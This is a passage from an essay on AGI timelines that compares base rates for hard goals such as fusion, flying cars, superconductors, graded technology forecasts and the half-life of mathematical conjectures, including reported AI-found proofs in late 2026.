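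Like fusion researchers, AI developers depend on continued funding, but they already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from language models that fall short of AGI. A half-finished fusion reactor produces nothing to sell, so its builders depend on politicians who may lose interest. This makes AI research less likely than fusion research to lose its funding, though a fall in investment could still delay it.

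### Flying cars and room-temperature superconductors

Whether flying cars count as a failure depends on how we state the goal. Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, a road vehicle with detachable wings, flew in 1949 and won American certification in 1956, but Taylor built only about half a dozen. The Aerocar met the goal of making a car that flies, but people still don't commute in flying cars because the vehicles are expensive, noisy and hard to fly safely. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay observed that automated grocery stores were also technically feasible, but people did not want them.

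The failure to find a room-temperature superconductor is more purely technical. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury loses all electrical resistance at about −269°C. By 1993 physicists had ceramics that did the same at about −140°C. Some hydrogen compounds do so at about −23°C, but only under more than a million times atmospheric pressure. *Nature* retracted two papers that claimed room-temperature superconductivity, one in 2022 and the other in 2023. After more than a century of effort, nobody has confirmed a material that superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure, although no known law of physics forbids one and it would have a large market.

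### Why famous cases mislead

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain in view. We still see successful technologies because we use them, while most failed projects leave little behind. Suppose inventors pursued 100 hard goals and met 40 of them within a century. If we remember three-quarters of the successes and one in six of the failures, we can list 30 successes and 10 failures. We would conclude that people meet 75% of hard goals, when the true figure is 40%.

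The list of unmet goals has the opposite bias. Goals leave the list when someone meets them, so the hardest ones remain, and a person who looks only at fusion and superconductors will think hard goals are hopeless.

The phrase "given enough time" also makes the optimist's claim hard to refute, because any unmet goal might still be met later. The only counterexamples are goals that turn out to be impossible, such as perpetual motion or trisecting an arbitrary angle with a ruler and compass. To test whether people usually meet hard goals, we need a list of goals written before the outcomes were known, and a deadline for meeting them.

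### Old forecasts, graded

Several researchers have graded lists of past technology forecasts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checks American predictions against what happened later. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) grades the hundred innovations that the leading futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in a 1967 book, called very likely by 2000. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) grades predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020. It also summarises a study by Fye and colleagues that scored forecasts by how close they came to the right year.

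| Study | Sample | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Predictions made from 1890 to 1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way, by the 1970s | Under half |
| Albright | 100 forecasts for 2000 | Eight judges rated it "okay" or better on average | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Forecasts 11 or more years ahead | The event came within 30% of the predicted wait | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 forecasts for 2020 | Demonstrated, on sale or in trial use anywhere | 76%, with partial credit |

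Different scoring rules account for much of the gap between 14% and 76%. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast of something twenty years ahead as correct only if it happened between 14 and 26 years later. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if a single working system existed in any country by the deadline, however early it came. If a weapon forecast in 1995 for 2020 went on sale in 2005, only Kott and Perconti's rule would count the forecast as correct.

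Kott and Perconti were also lenient in other ways. They and their ten judges all worked for the US Army. The judges gave partial credit, and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by favouring the judges who knew each field best. They had left out predictions too vague to grade. But they had removed forecasters' caveats, turning "possible if research goes well" into "will be available", which made the predictions harder to meet.

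Kahn and Wiener's forecasts look worse given how confident they were. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) tries to estimate the probability they had in mind. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that the innovations on their main list were very likely. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds from five to one against to five to one in favour, which suggests that they gave anything on the main list a chance above 83%. If so, they were far too confident, since fewer than half came true.

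Kahn and Wiener's successes included the widespread use of computers in business and television broadcasts direct from satellites. Their worst failures included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of their forecasts about computers and communications came true, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average accuracy score of 0.87 for forecasts about technologies that handle information and 0.65 for forecasts about those with physical effects. Albright argues that computing was easier to forecast because it already had long-running trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, which forecasters could extend. Kay thinks Kahn and Wiener also extended the trends in transport, materials and medicine, which then slowed.

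This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AGI, because AI depends on the same trends, although Herbert Simon's failed predictions were also about computers. A forecaster can use the falling price of computing to work out how much people will be able to buy, but she still has to guess how much AGI needs.

None of these rates measures how many goals people eventually met. Albright's judges could mark a forecast "not yet", meaning that it might still happen, but this counted as a miss. Wise's rate comes closest, because even his newest predictions were over 35 years old. Fewer than half of his predictions had come true or were on their way. The samples also mix goals that people pursued seriously with ideas that nobody funded. Hardly anyone worked on human hibernation in the late twentieth century, for example, so these rates are probably too low for goals that attract as much effort as AGI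 does.

### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb to grade the predictions in the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. He wanted to know whether predictions about the distant future are worthless. The writers were famous for their stories, so he was not choosing people for having been right. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead.

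| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous | Share correct, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated how surprising each prediction was when the writer made it. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the hardest predictions than on the rest, getting 48% and 58% of them right, while Heinlein got one of 17 right. Asimov foresaw in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine" and argues that careful work on AI should do at least as well as novelists' casual guesses.

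The software engineer Dan Luu was much harsher. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, graded their predictions as written, and found many too vague to score. Among the rest, Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil's admirers had claimed 86% for the same list of his predictions. Luu found better records among people who knew one industry deeply, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, but he picked them from memory because they had done well. Wise's larger sample showed almost no benefit from expertise.

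Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about a separate set of 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Volunteers had graded them on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky counted "weakly true" grades as true and found that false grades still outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Luu objected that a weakly true prediction is false as written, and that adding up the grades is misleading when each volunteer graded a different selection of predictions. A reply, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, agrees with Luu about adding up the grades and recalculates that between 3 and 14 of the 105 predictions count as true, depending on how one combines the grades.

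The reply disagrees with Luu about how to judge late predictions. If someone predicted in 1960 that something unlikely would happen by 2010, and it happened in 2011, they were wrong in a very different way from someone whose prediction never came true. Luu's standard is right for a company planning next year's products, but it is much too strict for judging whether people eventually meet hard goals, because it treats "a year late" and "never" alike. Kurzweil expected self-driving cars to be common by about 2010. They were not, but people in several cities now ride in them.

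### Mathematical conjectures

Mathematics avoids most of these arguments about scoring. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians suspect is true, and either someone has settled it or nobody has. AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and settled them. Allowing for those still open, it found that the waiting times roughly fitted a half-life of about 117 years, so that

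share still open after t years = 2^(−t/117)

This is a yearly chance of about 1 in 170, nearly twice the 1 in 300 that Davidson chose as a starting point for AGI. Two of the most famous open problems were solved in November 2026.

| Problem | Posed | Settled | Age | Share of conjectures still open at that age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 years | 37% |
| VP versus VNP | Late 1970s | November 2026 | About 47 years | 76% |
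| P versus NP | 1971 | Still open | 55 years | 72% |

The Riemann hypothesis describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of it and of a generalised form, found with Claude, on 20 November. A much shorter version of 76,000 lines followed five days later. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the proofs of both forms by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

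VP versus VNP concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. The determinant adds and subtracts a huge number of products, and the alternating signs allow shortcuts that let a computer work it out quickly. The permanent adds the same products without changing any signs. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it needs must eventually outgrow any fixed power of the grid's size. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

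P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in early December. Experts disagree about how long it will stay open. Aaronson wrote in late November that he now feels "in my bones" that a proof is not far off. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, stood by his old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". Fortnow may be right, because a false start in mathematics can look very promising, but Wilbur Wright was just as pessimistic about flight in 1901.

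The half-life describes the work of human mathematicians, and it may already be out of date. At a yearly chance of 1 in 170, the chance that two particular conjectures would both be resolved in a given month is about one in four million. A base rate is reliable only while people keep searching in the same way. If AI takes over much of AI research, the long waits of the past will also overstate the wait for AGI, though AI researchers have no proof checker to confirm that they have succeeded.

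Conjectures are also easier to settle than engineering goals are to meet, because disproving a conjecture settles it, while proving AGI impossible would not meet the goal of building it. Wikipedia's selection of conjectures distorts the half-life in both directions. Conjectures proved within a year rarely became famous, so their absence makes the typical wait look longer. Many obscure conjectures that nobody has settled are also missing, which makes the wait look shorter.

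### Which class AGI belongs to

The strongest reason to think AGI is achievable is that human brains exist. A brain is a physical object with general intelligence that weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs at body temperature and uses about 20 watts. So the laws of physics allow general intelligence in a small, low-power object.

Other goals had natural examples as well, and they have been of varying use to engineers.

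| Goal | Natural example | How much the example promised |
|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Birds | A light body can fly with modest power |
| Fusion power | The sun | Fusion releases energy, but the sun confines its fuel with the gravity of 330,000 Earths |
| Room-temperature superconductors | None known | Nothing |
| AGI | Human brains | General intelligence fits in a small object that uses little power |

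By this measure, AGI looks more like flight than fusion. Engineers cannot copy the way the sun holds its fuel together, which is the hardest part of fusion. A brain does not need the sun's extreme conditions. Like flight, AGI also has many competing teams and a large market for whoever succeeds.

The existence of brains shows that a physical system can be generally intelligent, but not that a digital computer can be. It is plausible that one can, because a computer can in principle simulate any physical process whose laws we know well enough, but the simulation might be far too slow or expensive. The existence of brains also doesn't show that researchers can find the design. Evolution produced brains without anyone understanding them, and neuroscientists still cannot explain in detail how they work. But AI researchers may reach general intelligence by a different method, just as aeroplanes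 fly without flapping their wings.

We also can't tell from a natural example when engineers will match it. People had watched birds for thousands of years before the Wrights flew, and the *New York Times* editorial was badly wrong because it treated the time evolution took as a guide to how long engineers would need. Even the date when serious work began is only a loose guide to when it will succeed. George Cayley drew an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion in 1799, and the first powered flight came 104 years later. AI research began as a field in 1956, so an equally long wait would end in 2060. But the Wrights needed a light petrol engine, which nobody could have built in Cayley's day, and most of the 104 years passed before one existed.
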